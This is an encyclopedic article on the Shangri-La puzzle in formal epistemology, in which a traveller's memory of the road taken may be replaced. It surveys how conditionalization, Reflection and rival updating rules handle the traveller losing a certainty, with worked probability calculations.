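# The Shangri-La puzzle: memory replacement, conditionalization and reflection

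## The two roads and the rules they are said to break

The Shangri-La puzzle is a thought experiment in formal epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies rational belief mathematically. Frank Arntzenius introduced it in his 2003 paper *Some problems for conditionalization and reflection*. A traveller becomes certain of something on excellent evidence, suffers no lapse of memory or reasoning, and later seems bound to give up that certainty. On the standard Bayesian account of how beliefs should change, a rational person never does this. Philosophers disagree about whether the account needs revising or the traveller should have stayed certain.

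### The journey

By law, travellers may enter Shangri-La only if, once inside, they no longer know which road they took. There are two roads, one through the mountains and one by the sea. A traveller and the city's guardians devise a plan that satisfies the law. The guardians toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, the traveller goes through the mountains and keeps the memory of that journey for good. If it lands tails, the traveller goes by the sea, and at the moment of entry the guardians replace the memory of that journey with a false memory of travelling through the mountains. The traveller knows the whole plan from the outset and still knows it on arrival.

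Suppose the coin lands heads. To follow what happens next we need the notion of a credence, a degree of belief running from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). Before the toss the traveller's credence in heads is 1/2, because the coin is fair. On the road the traveller sees mountains, knows that only heads leads there, and moves to 1. Inside the city, Arntzenius argues, the credence should go back to 1/2. (Had the coin landed tails, the sequence would have been 1/2, 0, 1/2.)

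His argument for the last step is short. The traveller has vivid memories of the mountains, but also knows the plan, and so knows that "you would have had the memories that you have either way", in words that Schwarz (2008) quotes in *I'm certain that I went by the Mountains*. Memories that were bound to be there whatever the coin did are no evidence about the coin. The only relevant information left is that the coin was fair. Write H for heads and M for having mountain memories in Shangri-La. M has probability 1 if the coin landed heads and probability 1 if it landed tails, so Bayes's theorem gives

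P(H | M) = (1 × 1/2) / (1 × 1/2 + 1 × 1/2) = 1/2.

The traveller cannot appeal instead to the memory of having been certain on the road, because a sea traveller would also seem to remember a confident ride through the mountains. In ordinary life this sort of appeal works well. Schwarz has forgotten how he learned that carbon has atomic number 6, but his readiness to judge that it does is some evidence that he once learned it.

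Arntzenius's argument assumes, without saying so, that what a person should believe at a time depends on the evidence the person has at that time. Schwarz calls this the Present Evidence Principle. Without it, the neutrality of the traveller's present memories would not establish the verdict of 1/2, because having plainly seen the mountains yesterday might still count. Schwarz noted in 2008 that Arntzenius seemed to have convinced everybody who had written on the case. Schwarz himself rejects the principle, and his *Dynamic Rationality and Disproportionate Belief* (2025) argues at length for keeping beliefs that earlier evidence supported. The verdict is therefore still in dispute, but if it is correct, it counts against two well-known rules of rational belief.

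### Why conditionalization cannot bring the credence down

Conditionalization is the standard Bayesian rule for learning from evidence. In the formulation that Meacham gives in *Ur-Priors, Conditionalization, and Ur-Prior Conditionalization*, a person with credences Cr who gets evidence E should move to new credences

Cr_new(A) = Cr(A | E), where Cr(A | E) = Cr(A and E) / Cr(E),

provided that Cr(E) is above zero. Here E has to be everything the person has learned, and nothing stronger. The traveller's first change of mind obeys the rule. Before the toss, "heads and I see mountains" has credence 1/2, "I see mountains" also has credence 1/2, and the ratio is 1.

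The second change cannot happen by conditionalization. Once the credence in heads is 1, the credence in tails is 0, so the credence in "tails and E" is also 0 for any evidence E. All of the credence in E then lies in "heads and E", which makes the ratio Cr(heads and E) / Cr(E) equal to 1. A person who conditionalizes can therefore go from 1/2 to 1 in a single step, but no further evidence can return them to 1/2.

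The problem remains even if nobody should ever be completely certain of anything. Suppose the road is foggy and the traveller reaches a credence of only 0.99 in heads. The traveller will arrive with mountain memories however the coin landed, so those memories have probability 1 given heads and probability 1 given tails, and conditionalizing on them leaves the credence at 0.99. Arntzenius's argument still yields 1/2. Conditionalization does not permit that change, because nothing the traveller learns at the gate bears on the coin, according to the credences held on the road.

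Starting from the traveller's credence before the toss doesn't remove the conflict with conditionalization either. Meacham distinguishes a sequential reading of the rule, which relates a person's credences just before and just after each new piece of evidence, from an interval reading, which relates the credences at any two times using all the evidence received in between. On the interval reading we start from 1/2, but the evidence received by the time of arrival includes the sight of the mountains, and conditionalizing on that gives 1. We get 1/2 only if we leave out the sight of the mountains and count just the evidence the traveller has on arrival, as several proposed replacements for conditionalization do.

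### Reflection between the road and the city

The second rule concerns a person's opinions about their own future opinions. Bas van Fraassen proposed it in 1984 under the name Reflection. In the notation of Briggs (2009), in *Distorted Reflection*, with Cr₀ for credence now and Cr₁ for credence at some later time, it reads

Cr₀(A | Cr₁(A) = r) = r.

Under reflection, your current credence in A, given that your later credence in A will be r, should be r. Briggs describes someone who follows this rule as treating their future self as an expert. If you are unsure what your later credence will be, your current credence must therefore equal your expected later credence, which is the average of the possible values weighted by how likely each is.

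*Belief and the Problem of Ulysses and the Sirens* (van Fraassen 1995) motivates the rule with an imagined weather forecaster who says on the evening news that there is a 50% chance of rain. The forecaster's own manual for updating overnight puts the morning figure below 20% in every scenario. We can see that something is wrong with the evening figure without knowing whether it will rain. Van Fraassen draws a more general version of the principle from this example: a person's present opinion must lie within "the range spanned by the possible opinions" that the person may have later.

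The two rules are connected. Suppose a person is going to learn exactly one of the propositions E₁, …, Eₙ and will conditionalize on it. By the probability calculus,

Cr(A) = Cr(E₁) × Cr(A | E₁) + … + Cr(Eₙ) × Cr(A | Eₙ).

The conditional credences on the right are the ones the person may end up with, so the present credence is a weighted average of them and must lie within their range. Anyone who foresees conditionalizing in this way will satisfy Reflection. Van Fraassen does not think rationality requires us always to conditionalize, and he offers Reflection as a weaker requirement that might hold even where conditionalization does not.

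The traveller on the mountain road violates reflection. The traveller's credence in heads is 1 but, having thought the plan through, the traveller is sure that it will be 1/2 on arrival. The present credence therefore lies outside the range of possible later credences, which contains only 1/2. The formula requires Cr(heads | my credence on arrival will be 1/2) to be 1/2. But because the traveller is already certain of the condition, this conditional credence equals the present credence in heads, which is 1.

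Reflection fails only between the road and Shangri-La. Before the toss, the traveller's credence in heads is 1/2, and the traveller expects it to be 1/2 in Shangri-La however the coin lands, so Reflection holds between those two times. It also holds between the time before the toss and the road, because the credence on the road is equally likely to be 1 or 0, which averages to 1/2.

Philosophers already knew of counterexamples to Reflection, and Briggs sorts them into types. In one, from David Christensen, you are about to take a drug, LSQ, that will make you 99% confident you can fly by flapping your arms. In another, from William Talbott, you are eating spaghetti tonight and know that you will later forget this, remembering only that you eat spaghetti at one dinner in ten. Van Fraassen answers cases like the first by holding that the principle covers only opinions the person can now recognise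 as genuinely their own, which a drugged mind may not produce. This defence hardly applies to the mountain traveller, who takes no drug and whose memories are all accurate. Briggs classifies Shangri-La separately, as a case of "apparent memory loss". Spohn (2023) treats it as well known that Reflection holds only under restrictions, though what those restrictions should be is a further question.

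### Spreading and shifting

The mountain traveller forgets nothing but still loses certainty about the coin toss. According to Arntzenius, this happens because two different courses of experience end in the same state. On the road, travellers can tell how the coin landed, because heads sends them through the mountains and tails by the sea. At the gate, the guardians replace a sea traveller's memories with those of a mountain traveller, so experience no longer distinguishes the two outcomes. The mountain traveller loses information because of what would have happened on the other road. Arntzenius calls this spreading, because credence concentrated on one possibility spreads to others that the traveller had ruled out. He traces the Sleeping Beauty puzzle, in which a sleeper may wake twice without remembering the first time, to the same source.

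Spreading differs from what Arntzenius calls shifting, the change that beliefs about the time must undergo simply because time passes. He illustrates shifting with a case he credits to John Collins. A prisoner has two clocks, one an hour ahead of the other, and thinks each equally likely to be right. If a fair coin lands heads, the jailers will switch off the light at midnight; if tails, they will leave it on. When the clocks read 11:30 and 12:30 and the light is still on, the prisoner can exclude one of the four equally likely combinations, heads with the fast clock right, so the credence in heads falls to 1/3. The prisoner's memory is sound throughout, but the prisoner has had to replace the opening belief, "it is now six or seven o'clock", with "it is now half past eleven or half past twelve". Conditionalization cannot accommodate even this change, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's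 *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) explains, since someone certain at 11:30 that it is not yet noon must be able to drop that certainty half an hour later. *Self-location is no problem for conditionalization* (Bradley 2011) defends the rule against the prisoner case.

In Shangri-La, the traveller starts out not knowing how the coin landed, learns it on the road, and no longer knows it in the city. The passage of time doesn't explain this change, because "The coin landed heads" has the same truth value on the road and in the city, and we can suppose that the traveller has a perfectly accurate watch.

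### Could the credence become vague instead?

Arntzenius reports in a footnote that van Fraassen responded to the case by suggesting that the traveller's credence in heads should become completely vague on arrival. Van Fraassen was willing to give up conditionalization but wanted to keep Reflection. A vague credence can't be represented by a single number. For example, someone who thinks rain is at least twice and at most three times as likely as no rain has a credence spread over the interval from 2/3 to 3/4.

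Van Fraassen had already used the idea in print in 1995 to deal with ordinary forgetting. He is sure that he ate a croissant this morning, but in a year he will not remember it. If his credence then were a definite low number, his certainty today would conflict with Reflection. So he proposes that in a year he should have definite opinions about how many croissants he used to eat in a week, but no opinion about that particular morning. Having no opinion is represented by the interval from 0 to 1, which contains every credence he might hold now, so Reflection is satisfied automatically.

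In Shangri-La, only complete vagueness would work. The mountain traveller's credence on the road is 1 and the sea traveller's is 0, so their intervals on arrival must extend to 1 and 0 respectively. The two arrive in the same state of mind, and if they are to have the same credence there, it must cover the whole range from 0 to 1. A narrower interval, such as 0.4 to 0.6, would leave both of them in violation.

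Arntzenius replies by imagining two travellers who make the trip together. The first never looks out of the window, so this traveller learns nothing about the road and has a credence of 1/2 in heads throughout. The guardians don't need to alter the memory of someone who saw nothing. Van Fraassen accepts all of this. The second traveller looks out and becomes certain how the coin landed, but on van Fraassen's proposal enters the city with no usable opinion about the coin. Arntzenius finds it odd to penalise the second traveller for looking, since on arrival both travellers know that a fair coin decided the road and have nothing else to go on.

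If the second traveller's position differs from the companion's because the second traveller once had proof, that would be a reason for the second traveller to be more confident of heads than the companion. Van Fraassen's proposal instead denies the second traveller even the companion's credence of 1/2. It satisfies the letter of Reflection by giving up a perfectly good opinion about a fair coin, so the reply looks weak, whatever one thinks of vague credences elsewhere.

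### Devices that work only some of the time

The original story has an all-or-nothing feature, since memory replacement is certain on one road and impossible on the other. Arntzenius extends his diagnosis to devices that operate by chance, and on both roads. Suppose that on the mountain road there is a chance of 0.1 that the guardians swap the traveller's memories for memories of the sea, and that on the sea road there is a chance of 0.3 that they swap them for memories of the mountains. A traveller arrives with mountain memories. Two histories could have led to this:

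- heads, with the memories left alone: 1/2 × 0.9 = 0.45
- tails, with the memories replaced: 1/2 × 0.3 = 0.15

Arntzenius's reasoning about the original case implies that a traveller who arrives with mountain memories should have a credence in heads of 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.15) = 0.75. A traveller who arrives with sea memories should have a credence in heads of 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.35) = 0.125.

If a traveller came by the mountains and nobody touched their memories, their credence in heads goes from 1/2 to 1 and then down to 0.75. This fall is smaller than in Shangri-La, but conditionalization rules it out too. The traveller also violates reflection. On the mountain road their credence is 1, but they expect to arrive with a credence of 0.75 nine times in ten and 0.125 otherwise, which averages 0.6875. Before the toss, reflection is still satisfied. The traveller then has a 0.6 chance of arriving with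 mountain memories and a 0.4 chance of arriving with sea memories, so their expected credence is 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.125 = 1/2, the same as their credence at that time.

If a is the chance of memory replacement on the mountain road and b the chance on the sea road, a traveller with mountain memories should have a credence in heads of (1 − a) / (1 − a + b). Shangri-La is the case where a is 0 and b is 1. When a is 0, any value of b above zero should leave the mountain traveller less than certain of heads. If the sea-road device had only a one in a hundred chance of working, the traveller should enter the city with a credence of about 0.99. Conditionalization cannot lower the credence of someone who was certain on the road even by that much.

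## Updating rules that allow certainty to be lost

Philosophers who accept that the mountain traveller should return to a credence of 1/2 need a rule that permits the return. Conditionalization adjusts a person's credences for the certainties they gain but not for those they lose. Titelbaum (2007), in *Unlearning What You Have Learned*, proposed a rule that adjusts for both, which he calls Generalized Conditionalization, and used Shangri-La to show why Bayesians need such a rule. He later defended it at length in a book, *Quitting Certainties* (2013).

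### Generalized Conditionalization

Choose any two times, t and u, and compare what the person is certain of at each. Let L be the conjunction of everything they are certain of at t but not at u, and G the conjunction of everything they are certain of at u but not at t. If t is the earlier time, L is what they have lost and G is what they have gained. The rule requires that

Cr_u(A | L) = Cr_t(A | G),

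provided that Cr_u(L) and Cr_t(G) are both above zero. As Smith (2013), in a review of *Quitting Certainties*, explains, this reduces to ordinary conditionalization when the person loses nothing. The left-hand side is then simply the new credence in A, and the right-hand side is the old credence in A given what the person has learned.

The two sides match because both draw on everything the person is certain of at either time. At u, the person adds to their current certainties by supposing the ones they have lost since t. At t, they add to their current certainties by supposing the ones they will gain by u. According to Wilson (2014), another review of *Quitting Certainties*, Titelbaum grounds the rule in "suppositional consistency", the idea that being certain of one thing and supposing another should lead to the same credences as supposing the first and being certain of the second. For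 example, someone who knows that it is raining and supposes that the bus is late should expect the same number of passengers as someone who knows that the bus is late and supposes that it is raining.

We can now apply the rule to the journey, writing H for heads as before. Between the start and the road, the traveller gains H and loses nothing, so Cr_road(H) = Cr_start(H | H) = 1. Between the road and the city, the traveller loses H and gains nothing relevant. The rule then gives

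Cr_city(H | H) = Cr_road(H),

or 1 = 1. This holds whatever credence above zero the traveller has in heads on arrival, so comparing the road with the city tells us nothing about what that credence should be. But the rule applies to any two times, and we can also compare the city with the start. The traveller has gained a certainty and lost it again, which leaves L and G empty, and so

Cr_city(H) = Cr_start(H) = 1/2.

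D'Alfonso (2014), also reviewing *Quitting Certainties*, reports the same result. The mountain memories do not affect this result, because the traveller knew from the start that they would arrive with such memories. The memories do matter when the guardians' devices work only some of the time. With the earlier chances of 0.1 and 0.3, a traveller who arrives with mountain memories has learned M since the start, so the rule gives Cr_city(H) = Cr_start(H | M) = 0.75, as Arntzenius's reasoning did.

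The traveller may stop being certain of heads, but may not arbitrarily change their mind about what to expect if the coin did land heads. Suppose that on the road they had a credence of 0.3 that snow would close the pass that night, and that H is the only certainty they lose at the gate. In the city, their credence that snow will close the pass, given heads, must still be 0.3.

Generalized Conditionalization does not, however, establish that the traveller should stop being certain of heads. In Titelbaum's framework, the modeller first specifies what the person is certain of at each time, and the rule then constrains their other credences. We obtained 1/2 by specifying that the traveller is no longer certain of heads in the city. If we instead specify that they stay certain, they have gained the certainty of heads since the start and lost none, so the rule gives 1 and they obey it too. Titelbaum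 does show how a rational person could lose a certainty and what credence they should then fall back to.

Smith raises a difficulty about gradual forgetting. He imagines rolling a six, seeing it, and having no memory of the roll a year later. His credence that he rolled a six goes from 1/6 to 1 and eventually back to 1/6, as the rule allows. But memories usually fade, so at some point he will be only slightly less than certain. If he has lost the certainty that he rolled a six and his other certainties are irrelevant to the roll, the rule requires his credence to drop at once from 1 to 1/6. One could reply that he is still certain that he seems to remember a six, which keeps his credence high. Smith answers that this certainty may fade too, and that it is hard to believe that every small loss of confidence involves losing some certainty. The objection matters little for the original Shangri-La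 story, in which the guardians act in an instant, but it suggests that the rule is not a complete account of forgetting.

### Starting from an ur-prior

A different approach does away with comparisons between one time and another. In his survey of such proposals, which go back to the 1950s, Meacham calls the rule Ur-Prior Conditionalization. An ur-prior is a hypothetical starting credence function, up, which stays fixed while the person's evidence changes. If E is the person's total evidence at a time, their credences at that time should be

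Cr(A) = up(A | E).

Meacham identifies two reasons why conditionalization requires people's credences to depend on evidence they have forgotten. Conditionalization uses all the evidence they have ever received, and it starts from earlier credences that the forgotten evidence has already shaped. The ur-prior rule instead uses only their present evidence and starts from credences that no evidence has shaped.

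In Shangri-La, the traveller's evidence includes the plan, K. Suppose the rest is M, "I seem to remember mountains". The ur-prior should treat the coin as fair, so up(H | K) = 1/2. Bayes's theorem then gives up(H | K and M) = 1/2, by the same calculation as in Arntzenius's argument.

Now suppose that the traveller's evidence also includes S, "I saw the mountains". Given the plan, S has probability 1 if the coin landed heads and 0 if it landed tails, so

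up(H | K and S) = (1 × 1/2) / (1 × 1/2 + 0 × 1/2) = 1.

The same rule with the same ur-prior thus supports either verdict, depending on what counts as the traveller's evidence. Arntzenius's answer requires the evidence to be M alone. Weatherson (2015) argues in *Memory, Belief and Time* that facts learned in the past can remain part of a person's evidence, which would allow S to count.

The ur-prior rule's result in Shangri-La depends on how evidence is defined, and Meacham discusses two definitions. Colin Howson and Peter Urbach identify a person's evidence with the strongest proposition of which they are certain. On that definition the rule cannot settle the case, because whether the traveller's evidence includes heads depends on whether the traveller stays certain of heads. David Lewis identifies evidence with the possibilities compatible with a person's perceptual experiences and memories.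 On his definition the rule gives a credence in heads of 1/2 if every experience of seeming to remember counts as a memory. If only accurate memories count, it gives 1, since the mountain traveller's memory is accurate and could not be accurate if the coin had landed tails.

The ur-prior rule implies Generalized Conditionalization if we treat a person's certainties as their evidence. When credences at t and u both come from one ur-prior, both sides of Titelbaum's equation equal the ur-prior credence in A given the combined evidence from t and u. Wilson judges the two approaches essentially equivalent if each body of evidence permits only one set of credences. Titelbaum takes no position on whether it does.

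The ur-prior rule also helps people who have forgotten nothing. If someone miscalculated yesterday, conditionalizing today will carry the mistake forward, whereas returning to the ur-prior will correct it. The drawback is that a person's actual opinions yesterday don't constrain their opinions today. Only the fixed ur-prior keeps the person's views steady over time, and philosophers disagree about what it is. Meacham lists several candidates, including the credences a person should have with no evidence and the person's own standards for weighing evidence.

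### Losing certainty and losing track of time

Beliefs about the time also break conditionalization, but Meacham (2010), in *Unravelling the Tangled Web*, argues that before looking for one repair for both problems, we should separate the issues that the well-known puzzle cases combine. He places Shangri-La under internalism, here the view that what a person should believe depends only on what they have access to now. Arntzenius's verdict is plausible, Meacham argues, because the traveller no longer has access to the outcome of the toss or to their own earlier credences. But a person's past credences are never part of their present state, so the same style of argument would work against any rule that ties present credences to past ones. We need only imagine someone who cannot recover what they used to think.

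Meacham proposes a modest change to conditionalization for beliefs about the time. Someone watching an accurate clock at nine o'clock is certain that it is nine, and a minute later should be certain that it is 9:01. On his proposal, their new credence that it is 9:01 should equal their earlier credence that it would be 9:01 at the next moment, given that they would then have the evidence they now have. Schwarz proposed the same change. It gives the clock-watcher the right credence but doesn't help the mountain traveller. "The coin landed heads" will be true at the next moment if and only if it is true now, so a traveller who is certain of it on the road must remain certain in the city.

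Meacham therefore offers a separate rule for anyone who wants to respect internalism. A person who does not know what their earlier credences were should consider each credence function p they might have had, conditionalize it on their new evidence E, and average the results:

Cr(A) = sum over p of Cr(my earlier credences were p) × p(A | E).

The traveller in the city knows that their credence in heads on the road was either 1 or 0. Putting these values into the formula makes their current credence in heads equal to their credence that they were certain of heads on the road. But they were certain of heads if and only if the coin landed heads, so the formula only requires their credence in heads to equal itself. Generalized Conditionalization leaves the same gap between the road and the city. Titelbaum fills it by going back to the start, while Meacham suggests adding a principle such as Lewis's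 Principal Principle, on which a person's credence should match the known chance, here 1/2.

Meacham does not say whether Bayesians should accept the internalist rule or reject the intuition behind it. He grants that the rule is weak as a replacement for conditionalization, because it allows a person's opinions to change drastically from one moment to the next, as long as those at each moment fit together and fit the evidence.

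### The time-slice view

Some philosophers think no rule should directly link a person's credences at different times. Hedden defends this position in *Time-Slice Rationality*, and Sarah Moss has defended a similar one. On the time-slice view, what a person should believe at a given time depends on their mental state at that time, and their past opinions matter only through the traces left in that state. Hedden adds that a person should treat their own past and future opinions the same way as other people's.

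One of Hedden's arguments concerns a machine that scans a woman in New York, destroys her body, and builds exact duplicates of her in Los Angeles and San Francisco. Philosophers dispute whether either duplicate is the same person as the original. Conditionalization ties a duplicate's credences to the original's only if they are the same person, so we would have to settle that dispute to say what the duplicates should believe. Hedden finds this implausible, because it seems enough to know what evidence each duplicate has. He would replace conditionalization with a rule about what to believe given one's present evidence, and Reflection with a rule about deferring to experts.

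These replacements remove much of the Shangri-La puzzle. If the traveller's evidence on arrival is neutral about the coin, their credence in heads should be 1/2, despite their earlier certainty. On the road, the traveller has no reason to defer to their later self, who will know less about the coin.

The time-slice view rejects every rule that links different times, but it does not by itself imply Arntzenius's answer of 1/2. Hedden points out that his view is compatible with Timothy Williamson's, on which a person's evidence is everything they know and knowledge is a mental state. If the mountain traveller still knows in the city that they came by the mountains, that fact is part of their present evidence, and their credence in it should be 1.

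The view also has to explain what is wrong with changing one's mind for no reason. Hedden describes a physicist, Fickle Frank, who adopts a new interpretation of quantum mechanics every few hours without gaining any evidence. Hedden holds that Frank is irrational because his evidence, which stays the same all day, requires the same beliefs all day. He cannot give the natural explanation that Frank's opinions do not fit together over time. Hedden's explanation is unavailable to anyone who thinks the evidence leaves reasonable people free to favour different interpretations, because each of Frank's opinions may then be acceptable when he holds it.

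*Person moments make sense of anthropics*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, combines the time-slice idea with a defence of conditionalization. It denies that Arntzenius's cases require any other way of updating beliefs. It treats a person at a moment as an agent in their own right, and the credences of earlier agents as one source of information among others. If someone has tampered with the connection between an earlier agent and a later one, the later agent should take that into account. The traveller in the city would thus begin with a credence of 1/2 in heads, conditionalize on having mountain memories, and remain at 1/2, because under the plan the traveller would have those memories whether the coin landed heads or tails.

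The post's proposal keeps the formula but applies it to a momentary agent. Arntzenius's target was a rule for how a person's credences should develop from their earlier credences. A momentary agent has no earlier credences, so it has to start from something like an ur-prior. This makes the proposal hard to distinguish from Ur-Prior Conditionalization, and like that rule, it leaves open what the traveller's evidence is.

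### Restricting Reflection

Reflection also needs to be restricted. Under Briggs's Qualified Reflection, a person's credence in A, given that their later credence in A will be r, should be r if they are certain that they will conditionalize on whatever they learn and that what they learn will be true. Briggs proves this from the probability axioms and some idealizing assumptions. The mountain traveller's certainty on the road does not violate Qualified Reflection, because they don't meet the first condition. They expect to doubt their memories in the city and to abandon a certainty that conditionalization would preserve.

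Few people can be sure that they will always conditionalize, so Briggs adds a second principle, Distorted Reflection, which corrects for expected departures:

Cr₀(A | Cr₁(A) = r) = r − D_r.

D_r is the amount by which the person expects r to exceed the credence their evidence would support. To calculate it, we take each body of evidence the person might receive while ending up with credence r, subtract from r their present credence in A given that outcome, and average the differences, weighting each by how likely the outcome is. On the mountain road, r is 1/2 and the traveller's present credence in heads is 1 given every outcome they consider possible. D_r is therefore 1/2 − 1 = −1/2, and the formula gives 1/2 + 1/2 = 1, which is the traveller's credence in heads.

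The same calculation explains why Reflection holds between the start and the city even though the traveller expects to lose information along the way. Before the toss, the traveller thinks it equally likely that they will see the mountains, which would support a credence of 1, and that they will see the sea, which would support 0. Their credence in the city will be 1/2 either way, so

D_r = 1/2 × (1/2 − 1) + 1/2 × (1/2 − 0) = 0.

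Reflection holds here because the expected errors cancel out. Briggs notes that this can happen in other cases too, and calls it "something of a lucky evidential coincidence".

Distorted Reflection follows from the probability calculus, so everyone with consistent credences satisfies it. It therefore can't be used to judge whether the traveller's later change of mind is rational. Briggs assumes that conditionalization is the right way to update, and so counts the drop to 1/2 as a departure from what the evidence supports. Someone who agrees with Arntzenius can accept the formula but will reject that description of the drop. Van Fraassen hoped for a rule that binds people who do not conditionalize, but Qualified Reflection applies only to people who are sure they will conditionalize.

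Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2004) reply to Arntzenius in *Stopping to Reflect*, arguing that neither conditionalization nor Reflection is mandatory for a rational agent. They use two notions from probability theory. A person's information over time forms a filtration if they never lose the ability to tell apart possibilities they could once distinguish. A later time is a stopping time if the person can tell, when it comes, that it has come. If both conditions hold and the person conditionalizes, Reflection also holds.

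Arntzenius's example of a prisoner whose two clocks disagree by an hour shows why the later time has to be a stopping time. Suppose the later time is the true 11:30, when the light is certain to be on. If the slower clock is right, the clocks will read 11:30 and 12:30, and the prisoner's credence in heads will be 1/3. If the faster clock is right, they will read 10:30 and 11:30, and the credence will still be 1/2. The prisoner thinks these equally likely, so the expected later credence is 5/12, and Reflection fails. But the true 11:30 is not a stopping time, because the prisoner can't tell when it arrives. Suppose instead that the later time is when the clocks read 11:30 and 12:30, which the prisoner can recognise. There is a 3/4 chance that the light will then be on, making the credence 1/3, and a 1/4 chance that it will be off, making the credence 1. The expected credence is 1/2, as Reflection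 requires.

The filtration condition fails in Shangri-La, because travellers can tell heads from tails on the road but not after the guardians have made sure that everyone arrives with the same memories. The timing causes no trouble, since travellers know when they have entered the city.

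## Whether the traveller should have stayed certain

Arntzenius argues for 1/2 on the assumption that the traveller's evidence in the city is how things seem at that time. Weatherson rejects that assumption. On his historical view of evidence, people can reason from a fact they once learned, not just from the impression of remembering it. For example, Weatherson knows that the Chicago White Sox won baseball's World Series in 2005, though he doesn't remember learning it. He holds that his evidence is that they won, and that this has been his evidence since 2005.

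### Sati and Joe

Weatherson names the mountain traveller Hugh and gives him a hidden camera, so that his friend Laurie can watch the journey on a distant screen. Both see the mountains, and the guardians leave their memories alone. Yet many philosophers would say that Laurie can be certain that night which road Hugh took, but that Hugh cannot. One explanation is that evidence consists of present impressions. If Hugh had gone by the sea, Laurie would now remember the sea, while Hugh would still seem to remember mountains.

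Weatherson has a different explanation. He thinks memory preserves a fact as evidence unless the person forgets it or has good reason to think their memory unreliable. Hugh has such a reason, because the guardians told him at the outset that a coin toss would decide whether they falsified his memories. Weatherson therefore grants that Hugh can't rely on remembering the mountains. But he denies that people with the same impressions must have the same evidence, and he changes the story to explain why.

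In the new story, visitors must eat toast with either Vegemite or Marmite before they set out. Sati has always preferred Vegemite, so she chooses it and walks up by the mountains. The priests dislike people who choose Marmite, and toss a coin to decide which road each of them takes. Those who go by the mountains keep their memories. If they go by the sea, the priests replace their memories of the journey, the coin toss, choosing Marmite and ever having liked it. Joe chooses Marmite and goes by the sea. In the city, he and Sati both seem to remember a long-standing taste for Vegemite and a walk through the mountains.

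Weatherson thinks that Sati still knows how she came, even after an attendant explains the scheme to her, and that Joe should not be confident that he came the same way. If so, they have different evidence. Hugh would have had false memories if one coin toss had gone differently, but Sati would have needed a different upbringing as well as an unlucky toss. She learns that she would have had reason to distrust her memory if her life had gone differently, which is not a reason to distrust it now. Weatherson also argues that nobody could be required to show that memory is reliable before using it, because any information about its reliability would have to come from memory.

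How persuasive this is depends on what we think of Joe. Suppose that one visitor in ten chooses Marmite. Out of every 100 visitors, 90 choose Vegemite and arrive with true memories like Sati's, and about five arrive with false ones like Joe's. Someone who thinks evidence consists of present impressions can say that Sati and Joe should both be about 95% confident (90/95) that they came by the mountains, and that Joe is a reasonable man whom the priests have deceived. Weatherson would deny that these figures settle what Sati's evidence is, since he thinks we must know her evidence before we can say what is probable for her. On his view, Sati has the knowledge she seems to have, but his verdict that Joe's confidence is unreasonable is harder to accept.

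### Three Chests

Schwarz uses a case he calls Three Chests to show a drawback of giving genuine memories a special status. A treasure is in one of three chests, red, green or blue, and you think each equally likely. An experimenter opens the red chest in front of you on Monday and the green chest on Tuesday. If you see the treasure in either, the experimenter puts you, at midnight that night, into the state you would have been in had you found that chest empty. You know the plan from the start.

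By Wednesday you seem to remember two empty chests, no matter where the treasure is. Let Blue be the proposition that the treasure is in the blue chest. If only genuine memories count as evidence, your credence in Blue should be as follows.

| Treasure is in | Genuine memories on Wednesday | Credence in Blue |
|---|---|---|
| Blue chest | Red empty, green empty | Near 1 |
| Red chest | Green empty | 1/2 |
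| Green chest | Red empty | 1/2 |

Your credence in Blue starts at 1/3 and rises in every case. Before the first chest is opened, you can work out that your average credence on Wednesday will be about 2/3. Nothing about the experiment makes Blue more likely, so you can foresee that following your evidence will mislead you. A bookmaker could also profit, because on Sunday you would pay up to $0.66 for a ticket worth $1 if the treasure is not in the blue chest, and on Wednesday you would sell it back for $0.50.

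The same thing happens on the journey to Shangri-La. If genuine memories always count as evidence, a traveller who came through the mountains keeps a credence of 1 in heads. A traveller who came by sea has no genuine memory of either route, so their credence in heads rises to 1/2. Before the toss, the expected credence in heads on arrival is therefore 3/4, although the coin is fair.

Weatherson can avoid this result, because he doesn't think that genuine memories always count. The experimenter's warning about the tampering gives you reason to distrust your memories of both chests, and if you set those memories aside, your credence returns to 1/3. Schwarz anticipates a version of this reply, on which a memory counts only if it could not easily have been false, and adds that some unknown law of nature might guarantee that the treasure is in the blue chest. But you would still have had the warning,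 so such a law doesn't seem to affect a condition that depends on what you have reason to suspect. The historical view therefore gives the traveller little help, because it distorts the traveller's opinion about a fair coin unless it makes an exception for suspect memories, and with that exception the traveller ends up at 1/2 anyway.

### Keeping a belief without evidence for it

Schwarz's own argument for staying certain does not depend on what counts as evidence, because he thinks a rational person sometimes keeps a belief that their present evidence no longer supports. His main example is someone who builds an exact duplicate of their own brain in a vat. On Monday the builder is confident of being an ordinary person. On Friday the duplicate is awake, with the same experiences and apparent memories as the builder. If experiences and apparent memories are the only evidence, they fit being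 the builder and being the duplicate equally well, and anyone who follows them will become unsure which of the two they are. Schwarz says the builder should remain confident.

He appeals to a principle he calls "Expected News is No News": roughly, people should not revise a belief in response to information they knew they would receive. The builder knew on Monday that there would be a duplicate. The mountain traveller also knew on the road that they would have mountain memories in the city, so having those memories is no reason to change their belief.

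Schwarz adds that dropping the belief would make the builder foreseeably less accurate and open to losing bets. It would also permit a strange kind of self-deception. Someone who finds a lump that may be cancerous could arrange for 100 duplicates of themselves to be made with harmless lumps. Following the evidence would then make them confident that they were a duplicate, and therefore that their lump was harmless.

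Defenders of the time-slice view will object that the traveller in the city can't consult the credence they had on the road. Schwarz replies that conditionalization governs how a state of belief should develop, whether or not the person can later inspect the starting point. If you watch someone put two apples into an empty box and take one out, you should think that one is left, and you can only reach that conclusion by retaining the first observation. For an ideal agent, he says, "Forgetting is irrational". He compares forgetting to working on a mathematical problem, which an ideal agent would never need to do because it would already know the answer.

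This defence works best when the person is able to keep the belief. Nothing forces the builder to become unsure, but the traveller may be forced to, depending on what happens at the gate.

### Choosing a credence in advance

In *Shangri La Variations* (2022), Schwarz considers a gate that makes travellers' beliefs about their journey independent of what they believed before. They can decide in advance what credence in heads they will have in the city, but cannot make it depend on their earlier beliefs about the road. He asks which choice has the best expected accuracy. We can measure inaccuracy as the squared distance between a credence and the truth value (1 for true, 0 for false). A traveller who arrives with credence x in heads then has an inaccuracy of (1 − x)² if the coin landed heads and x² if tails.

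Before the toss, both outcomes have probability 1/2, so the expected error is

1/2 × (1 − x)² + 1/2 × x² = (x − 1/2)² + 1/4.

This is smallest when x is 1/2, where it equals 1/4. Planning to be certain of heads would double it to 1/2.

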